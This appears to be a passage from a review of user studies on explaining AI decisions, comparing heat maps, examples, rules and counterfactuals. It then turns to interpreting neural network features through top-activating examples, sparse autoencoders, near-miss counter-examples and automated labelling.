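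Other experiments suggest that heat maps are better than examples at revealing errors. In the barn-and-flagpole study by Yang and colleagues, the improvement on the classifier's errors did not come from the examples. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) used the same method to choose explanations for unaltered photographs that fool a classifier. Explanations, especially heat maps, helped people predict the classifier's mistakes. The maps helped people spot mistakes on these photographs more than they helped with ordinary mistakes, presumably because the classifier was more often responding to strange parts of the picture.

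A heat map that highlights an unexpected part of a picture works much like a counter-example, because it contradicts the belief that the classifier relies on the parts a person would use. An example picture shows the whole object, so users can keep this belief whatever the classifier responded to. But users can't tell from a heat map that the classifier has made a mistake if it used the same parts a person would.

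### Identifying the goal of a game-playing program

Examples did much better in a more recent comparison, although participants answered a different question. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They trained agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible.

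The 100 participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and had to pick its goal from four options. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would have produced about 100 correct answers for each kind.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers out of 400 | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar case | A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training | 213 | 3.56 |
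| Reward summary | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 140 | 3.01 |
| Action description | A description of the agent's next action | 115 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 91 | 3.23 |

Only the video explains by example, and it was the only one of the four explanations with which people clearly did better than guessing for every goal. However, it also showed what the agent did over time, while the heat map and the action description covered only the next move. A single move often fits several goals, since an agent might turn left to reach a dot or to avoid a ghost. The reward summary is a fairer comparison because it also covered later moves, and people still did much better with the video. The summary mainly helped people identify the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.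 To identify the others, people had to work out which goal would produce a particular pattern of rewards, whereas in the video they could simply watch what the agent did.

Questions about the agent that tried to lose a life also tested a misconception, because people expect a player to want to survive. With the action description, people chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct for 100 questions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agents were playing sensibly. With the video, 45 of the 100 answers about this agent were correct. Viewers of a video can see the character run into a ghost, which directly contradicts the expectation.

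The heat maps seem to have encouraged people to project their own reasoning onto the network. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues explain that a heat map can reveal a goal only if the network uses the same parts of the screen that people would use for that goal. Otherwise, people will consistently pick the goal for which they themselves would have used the highlighted parts.

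### Deciding whether to follow advice

In a second experiment, with 45 new participants, van der Waa and colleagues gave the insulin program some incorrect limits. For example, it advised a higher dose for heat only above 31 °C, instead of the correct 26 °C. The advice was right two-thirds of the time. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had chosen the right dose. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice and explanations but without this feedback.

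People who saw examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) followed the program's advice more often than people who saw no explanation. The result for rules is fragile, because the researchers excluded one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither kind of explanation led to significantly better decisions. Anybody who knew the correct limits could spot the program's mistakes from the rules, but participants had to work out those limits from 18 practice decisions. A precise figure such as 31 °C may have looked authoritative to participants who were still unsure of the limits.

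The participants also judged the program's reliability poorly. On average, they estimated its accuracy at 75% in both experiments, although it was always right in the first.

A larger experiment measured the benefits and harms of explanations separately. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to name the species of 12 birds using reference pictures. After answering, participants saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for seven birds, and could change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw either a heat map, the two most similar training images, or those images with heat maps.

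Everyone answered before seeing the suggestion, so the researchers could measure how often people who were wrong switched to a correct suggestion, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the suggestion was wrong.

| Explanation | Switched to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer despite a wrong suggestion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 66.9% |
| Heat map | 33% | 84% | 65.5% |
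| Similar birds | 49% | 79% | 65.4% |
| Similar birds with heat maps | 50% | 73% | 63.4% |

Examples seem to have made people more willing to accept a suggestion whether or not it was right. People who saw similar birds, with or without heat maps, switched to right suggestions significantly more often than people who saw only a heat map. They also gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. These effects roughly cancelled out, and none of the explanations improved on the suggestion alone. In the earlier digit experiments by Kenny, Ford and Keane's group, neighbours made wrong labels look slightly more correct, which suggested the same problem.

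Adding heat maps to the examples brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because people had too much to look at. The 2026 review found only two experiments that considered combining kinds of explanation, so there is little other evidence on whether combinations work better.

In the second part of the study, the same people had to work out what the AI had suggested for four new birds, using only the explanation. For one bird, the AI was wrong and both example images showed the species it had suggested. People with examples identified this suggestion about 34 percentage points more often (give or take 21) than people with heat maps. For another bird, the AI was right but only one example image matched its suggestion, and people with examples did about 29 points worse (give or take 24) than people with heat maps. Each result comes from a single bird, so it may depend on the particular picture.

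This task was also easier than forward simulation, because the explanation contained clues to the answer. A participant could recognise the species in the similar images, but Casolin and colleagues note that this didn't necessarily mean understanding why the AI had suggested it. In the first part, examples made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compared more kinds of explanation. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loans, with eight practice applications and eight in the main test. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this and one explanation:

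- the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a chart of SHAP scores
- a rule that, when it applies, gives the AI's prediction at least 95% of the time
- three counterfactual applications that the AI would have decided differently

The researchers expected SHAP scores to lead to the most accurate decisions but found no significant differences in accuracy. They nevertheless say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. The evidence for this did not meet their significance threshold (p = 0.0149, when they required 0.01), and direct comparisons between the groups found no difference.

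In a further exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals made people more likely to follow the AI's correct predictions but might also have made them less accurate on those predictions. These can't both be true when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who follows a correct prediction is right. Their figures more likely mean that counterfactuals improved decisions on the applications where the AI was wrong. If a new experiment confirmed this, the result would be useful, because most other explanations tested so far have done little to help people catch errors.

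The similar past applications had no measurable effect, although they looked almost the same on the screen as the counterfactuals. Both were shown as three applications with the differences from the current one highlighted. The differences in a counterfactual change the AI's prediction, but those between two real applications may not affect it.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any of the explanations. For one application, 85% of people followed a confident prediction that was wrong. For another, 56% rejected an unconfident prediction that was right. According to Cau and Spano, Cau's earlier study of stock trading found that people followed confident but wrong predictions more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature scores or rules.

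### Counter-examples and missing facts in logic

The most recent comparison concerns description logics, which are formal languages for recording facts about categories. Suppose someone has entered the ingredients of a Margherita pizza, all of them vegetarian, and the rule that vegetarian food contains only vegetarian ingredients. The reasoning program does not conclude that a Margherita is vegetarian, because nobody has stated that it has no other ingredients. People usually assume there are none, so a user may expect the program to reach that conclusion. This is a misconception about how the program treats missing information.

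*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining such a missing conclusion. A counter-example describes a hypothetical situation in which all the stated facts are true but the conclusion is false, such as a Margherita with ham. *Abduction* suggests facts that would make the conclusion follow if added, here that a Margherita has no other ingredients. This differs from the abductive explanations of a classifier, which pick out features that already guarantee its output.

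The participants were computer science students taking a course that covered logic. They saw an example of a missing conclusion with a counter-example, with abduction or with no explanation. They then judged whether similar statements followed from the facts. They averaged 21.5 out of 24 with counter-examples, 20.8 with abduction and 21.2 with no explanation.

This doesn't show that the explanations are equally good or that they are useless. Students without an explanation already got 88% of the answers right, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also recruited only 63 of the 158 participants they had calculated they needed.

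In interviews with 18 users of a program for editing such collections of facts, ten preferred abduction and six preferred counter-examples. Most found either one better than no explanation. Their task was to change the facts so that the missing conclusion would follow, which gives abduction an advantage because it suggests what to add. Someone who only wanted to know why the program had not called the pizza vegetarian might find the ham counter-example more helpful.

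Borgwardt and colleagues also studied proofs, which explain why a conclusion follows, to find out whether people who already know a subject need less detail. They did not compare proofs with counter-examples. In an online experiment, 95 people studied proofs about two invented subjects after watching a video that covered about half of the steps in one of them. The video made no significant difference to how many steps people opened, how long they took or how difficult they found the questions. The researchers repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic, and interviews suggested that some of them checked steps they had already learned because they doubted the video.

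### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what they asked people to do as well as in what they found:

| Study | Task | People | Explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues, first experiment | Predict insulin advice and name the decisive factor | 45 | Rules, examples or none | Rules helped people name the factor; no significant difference in prediction |
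| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict whether a network will find an animal | 64 | Examples, with or without heat maps | 60.7% correct with heat maps, 55.1% without |
| Towers and colleagues | Identify an agent's goal | 100 | Similar case, reward summary, action description or heat map | Similar case clearly best |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | Choose an insulin dose | 45 | Rules, examples or none | Both explanations increased reliance on the advice; neither improved decisions |
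| Casolin and colleagues | Name a bird | 274 | Heat map, examples, both or none | Examples increased acceptance of right and wrong suggestions |
| Cau and Spano | Approve or reject a loan | 288 | Examples, SHAP scores, rules, counterfactuals or none; also a group with no AI | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Borgwardt and colleagues | Judge whether a statement follows | 63 | Counter-examples, abduction or none | No significant difference; task too easy |

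All the systems were simple by today's standards, and none was a large language model, so these effects may be larger or smaller with current AI.

The studies disagree partly because they set different tasks. People did best when the explanation more or less contained the answer, as when the insulin rules stated what had decided the advice or the *Ms. Pac-Man* video showed the agent pursuing its goal. Predicting the output for a new input is harder because people have to generalise from the explanation, and neither examples nor formal explanations produced more than small gains on this task. Results will therefore tend to favour rules when participants are asked what decided an output, and examples of behaviour when they are asked about an agent's goal.

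The accuracy of the AI also affects which explanation appears to work. Suppose people start with the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If they then see its suggestion, their accuracy changes by

0.4·a·s − 0.6·(1 − a)·(1 − k)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, s is how often people who are wrong switch to a right suggestion, and k is how often people who are right keep their answer when the suggestion is wrong. If we take s and k from the bird experiment, an AI that is right 90% of the time would raise people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points when they see similar birds and 14 when they see only the suggestion. An AI that is right 30% of the time would lower their accuracy by 3 points with similar birds and hardly change it without them.

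In reality, people might rely less on an AI that is often wrong, but the calculation shows how one study could find that examples help and another that they do harm, even if people respond to them in the same way. Casolin and colleagues raise a similar concern about a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues. The AI was much more accurate than many of the participants, so following it was a good strategy overall, whichever explanation people saw.

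The choice and presentation of the examples matter too. In a 2023 study that included predicting people's incomes, Chen and colleagues reported better results for examples. According to Casolin and colleagues, participants said feature-based explanations were easier to use but made more accurate decisions with examples. Cau and Spano add that, on the income task, examples improved accuracy over working without AI only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people who saw feature-based explanations tended to rely on it too much. In the bird experiment, however, examples increased acceptance of wrong suggestions.

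One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues labelled their examples and Casolin and colleagues did not. A similar case whose label contradicts the AI's suggestion gives people a reason to doubt that suggestion. A similar but unlabelled picture mostly shows a resemblance, which makes the suggestion look plausible. Chen and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, which may have made them examine the examples more carefully.

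In the experiments on classifiers and advice, researchers never chose examples to contradict something the participants believed. The bird and loan experiments used the most similar past cases, and the insulin experiment used similar cases on either side of a limit. The students' counter-examples did contradict a likely expectation, but most of the students could do the task without them. The weak results for examples are therefore little evidence about how well examples would correct misconceptions if researchers first found out what people expected and then picked cases to refute it.

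People's prior knowledge also seems to matter, though its effects are hard to predict. Cau and Spano describe a study by Wang and Yin, which found that when people knew something about the subject, scores for each feature met more of the researchers' criteria than other explanations did. Knowledge can also make examples more persuasive. According to Casolin and colleagues, Morrison's group found that bird experts were more likely than others to be misled by examples that matched the AI's wrong suggestion. An expert may recognise a real resemblance that a novice would miss, and take it as evidence that the AI is right.

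Finally, asking people which explanation they prefer, or how well they understand it, can lead to different conclusions than testing them. In the first insulin experiment, people who saw rules rated their understanding higher than the control group did, but participants' ratings had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007). Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, although counterfactuals came closest to improving their decisions. People who judged the agents in *Ms. Pac-Man* felt they understood the action description almost as well as the video, but gave 98 fewer correct answers with the description.

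## Explaining the internal features of a neural network by cases

Researchers also use examples to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A network passes its input through layers of *units*, or neurons, and each unit produces a number, its *activation*. A unit in an image classifier might have a high activation for striped patterns and a low one for almost everything else. Nobody programs these responses, so researchers have to discover them, usually by running many inputs through the network, picking the ones that activate the unit most, and looking for what they have in common. These *top-activating examples* are exemplars of one unit's behaviour rather than the whole model's. A researcher who generalises from them can form a misconception about the unit, just as a user can about a classifier.

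### Photographs and synthetic images

*Feature visualisation* creates an example instead of searching for one. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Supporters argued that the resulting picture isolates what causes the response. Photographs isolate the cause less well, because a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, and the unit might respond to either.

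*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with synthetic images using the image classifier Inception V1. Ten people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic, while guessing would have given 50%. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

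In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants answered correctly 73% of the time when shown a single strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when shown nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs. Both the extra examples and the weakly activating images tended to help. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who hadn't.

The test was easy because one of the two new photographs was among those in the collection that activated the unit most, and the other was among those that activated it least. A participant who saw nine birds could pick the photograph with a bird without knowing which part of a bird mattered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore used two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square covering a different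 part. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

Participants were right 60% of the time without any examples and between 66% and 68% of the time with them, whether the examples were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63%. The examples therefore improved people's guesses only a little, and the synthetic images did not isolate the cause in the way their supporters had hoped.

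*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be if having more units let each one do a simpler job. In tests on 767 units from nine image networks, people predicted activations from photographs with about 80% accuracy for every network. The newest networks were no easier to understand than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old, and may have been harder. The largest network had only 89 million parameters, so the study can't rule out an improvement in today's far larger models.

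### What the top examples hide

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also made the test slightly harder for two of the networks. People saw the same extreme examples as before, but the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Such a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does. Even so, accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

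The nine photographs that most strongly activate a unit, out of a collection of a million, leave out 9,991 others in the top 1%. The nine may all show dogs while many of the rest show ropes or fences. These weaker activations matter because they also feed into the network's later layers. The researchers found no gap between the extreme activations and the rest that would suggest a separate kind of behaviour. So people had apparently learned what the most extreme images looked like, but not how the unit usually responds.

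Top examples also depend on the collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one collection would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped looking. Across four collections, the neurons they studied had an average of 2.5 patterns each.

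The researchers then repeated the search with random directions. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron, and a random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of them. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random samples. Because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce patterns about as often as single neurons do, a pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

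Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so if one sentence is at the extreme in some direction, similar sentences will be near it. The top ten will then share a subject, whatever the direction means. Sentences from Quora and Wikipedia also occupy different regions, so each collection supplies a different group of similar sentences. People's readiness to see patterns makes the problem worse. Some directions did have a stable meaning, since certain words became steadily more or less common along them in all four collections. But a list of the top ten sentences is a bad way to find these directions.

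### Labelling features automatically

Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting the activations of a layer as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the layer's list of activations and b is a constant. Each *learned feature* i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero for each input. These features describe the network's internal activity, whereas SHAP assigns scores to input features, such as a loan applicant's income.

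An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to examine. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use language models to label them:

1. They run 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) through the network and record where each feature is active.
2. They show a language model 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it to describe the pattern.
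3. They give the description to a language model with new passages, only some of which activate the feature, and ask it to predict which ones do.

The third step is forward simulation with a language model in place of a person. In *detection*, the model judges whole passages. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. A description that names the right word but not the context it needs can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Scores correlated with people's ratings of the descriptions at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

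Paulo and colleagues also varied the passages in the second step. Descriptions based only on top-activating passages were concise and specific, and they helped the scoring model reject inactive passages, but they covered weaker activations badly. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. A researcher who uses only top-activating passages to both write and test descriptions will not discover that the descriptions cover weaker activations badly.

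More recent methods mix strong and weak activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds texts that don't activate the feature, then tests the description by having a model predict the activation range of 50 new texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates the description from the feature's direction instead of from examples, though it uses activating passages to check the quality of reference descriptions.

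### From "dogs" to "dogs on leads"

Suppose a feature in an image network is active only for dogs on leads. The top-activating photographs all show dogs, so a language model describes the feature as "dogs". To test this, a researcher takes ten new photographs that activate the feature and ten that don't. The result depends on which inactive photographs the researcher chooses:

| Ten inactive photographs | "Dogs" | "Leads" | "Dogs on leads" |
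|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, bowls and trees | 20 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dogs without leads | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Leads without dogs | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The photographs of cars, bowls and trees can't distinguish "dogs", "leads" and "dogs on leads", because they show neither dogs nor leads. The photographs of unleashed dogs are counter-examples to "dogs". Once they are included, that description predicts when the feature activates no better than guessing, and the researcher has to narrow it. But they are not counter-examples to "leads", so the researcher needs a third set, such as photographs of leads hanging on hooks, to rule it out. Each near-miss has to lack one part of the description and keep the rest.

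Random sampling rarely supplies enough near-misses. Suppose a feature activates only on photographs of dogs on leads, and a collection of 10,000 photographs has 400 that show dogs, 40 of them on leads. Of the 9,960 inactive photographs, only 360 show unleashed dogs. A random sample of ten inactive photographs will include no unleashed dogs about 69% of the time, and the description "dogs" will score 98% on average. Yet 90% of the dogs in the collection don't activate the feature, so anyone who relied on the description would usually be wrong about dogs.

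### Finding near-misses for real features

The research group EleutherAI made the same criticism of random inactive texts, and proposed testing with texts that activate "neighbouring" features, whose directions dᵢ are similar. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* now scores descriptions on both random inactive texts and harder ones that activate a neighbouring feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They report that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and that such sentences refute them more effectively.

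Another way to test a description is to generate new texts from it and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

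A description can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined the labels that experts had written for 722 features in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels. 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

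Features in different layers may respond to much the same words, so sharing a label isn't necessarily a mistake. But the experts' notes show that some of these features differed. For example, one was active for plural nouns in algebra, and another for plural nouns in several languages. McCann proposes a test that would detect such differences. A judge sees one text that activates only the feature being tested and another that activates only a similar feature, then decides which fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% if both texts contained plural nouns. McCann didn't run this test, so we don't know how many current labels would fail it.

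In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) measured how much near-misses improve labels. For each activating image, their program finds a near-miss, which is the most similar image with below-average activation. A language model that can read images is then given both sets and describes what is present only in the activating images. For one neuron, the activating images showed cats in cartons, and the near-misses showed that the neuron responded to the cartons rather than the cats.

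With only activating images, the model produced 390 different labels out of 600, compared with 529 when it also saw the contrasting ones. The researchers then added the new labels to a list of standard names and had five versions of labelling methods choose the best label for each unit. Averaging their results gives the following figures:

| Labels available | Activation for images generated from the chosen label, as a share of the maximum | Correlation between label and activation, skin lesions |
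|---|---|---|
| Standard names | 38.3% | 0.17 |
| With labels from activating images | 41.4% | 0.18 |
| With labels from activating and contrasting images | 42.3% | 0.22 |

For ordinary photographs, most of the improvement came from having descriptive labels at all, and the contrasting images added only about one percentage point. The contrasting images helped more with skin lesions, where activating images shared irrelevant properties such as the type of close-up. Even there, a correlation of 0.22 means the labels captured only a small part of the features' behaviour. The researchers used other AI models for all these measurements, so the study doesn't show whether the labels would help a person predict anything.

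They also used the contrasting images in choosing a label. Their method represents each image by a list of numbers φ, scaled to length 1, that captures its content, and subtracts what an activating image x⁺ shares with its contrasting image x⁻:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The angle brackets denote the similarity of the two images, and γ sets how much to subtract. The program then picks the label that best matches v, averaged over many pairs of images. For one feature whose top images nearly all contained spiders, the subtraction changed the label from "spider" to "spider web", and images generated from the new label activated the feature much more strongly. Across the photograph tests, labels from this method with γ = 1 produced 43% of the maximum activation on average, compared with 38% for a similar method without the subtraction.

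Subtracting too much can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Another feature responded to elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. The method removed so much of what the animals had in common that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". Similarly, removing everything that photographs of leashed dogs share with photographs of unleashed dogs might leave only "leads".

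### Changing the feature and observing the output

A description can predict when a feature is active without explaining what the feature does. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature while the network is running and see whether the output changes. For the "dogs on leads" feature, this could mean setting it to zero and checking whether the classifier still outputs "dog". If it does, the classifier didn't need the feature for that output.

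Paulo and colleagues score descriptions of such effects by comparing text that a language model generates with and without the change:

S = average log p(z | changed text) − average log p(z | normal text)

Here z is the description, and p is the probability a second language model assigns to it after reading the text. A high score means the description fits the changed text better. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs that activated it. Across features, the scores for effects correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing scores. A feature whose inputs are hard to describe may therefore have an effect that is easy to describe, and a good label for the inputs does not guarantee a good label for the effect.

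Both kinds of evidence matter for claims that a feature represents reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones, but the two differ in too many ways at once. Reasoning texts contain characteristic words, such as "therefore", and a feature that responds to those words will pass the comparison. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by inserting tokens into texts and having a language model search for counter-examples. A conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that some versions of the top reasoning texts suppressed the feature. In a small test, changing the features also had little effect on the model's performance.

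Good scores on both kinds of test don't show that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had random parts. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found that random directions in BERT produced as many convincing patterns as real neurons. Paulo and colleagues did find that a trained SAE scored differently from an entirely random one when they changed the features, but an entirely random SAE is a weaker baseline than a partly random one.

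The causal tests themselves can be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audits a standard set of SAE tests and concludes that researchers should stop using two of them, both of which remove features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) describes most feature validation as still correlational and proposes a statistical procedure that removes each feature repeatedly while limiting the share of false discoveries.

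Some AI agents now search for counter-examples and test effects on their own. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes one that edits and generates images to test its ideas about an image model. The agent then predicts the model's scores on new images and starts again if the predictions are wrong. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that revises three descriptions together: what activates a feature, how the feature affects the output, and how the two are connected.

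Such agents still have difficulty finding the right feature to test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had agents find features for given subjects, such as Portuguese or real estate, and compared their choices with an expert one. Claude Opus 5 chose the expert feature in 25 of 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24. In 21 attempts, Sonnet came across the expert feature but didn't test it. Opus did this in five attempts, but in 27 others it tested the expert feature and then chose a different one.
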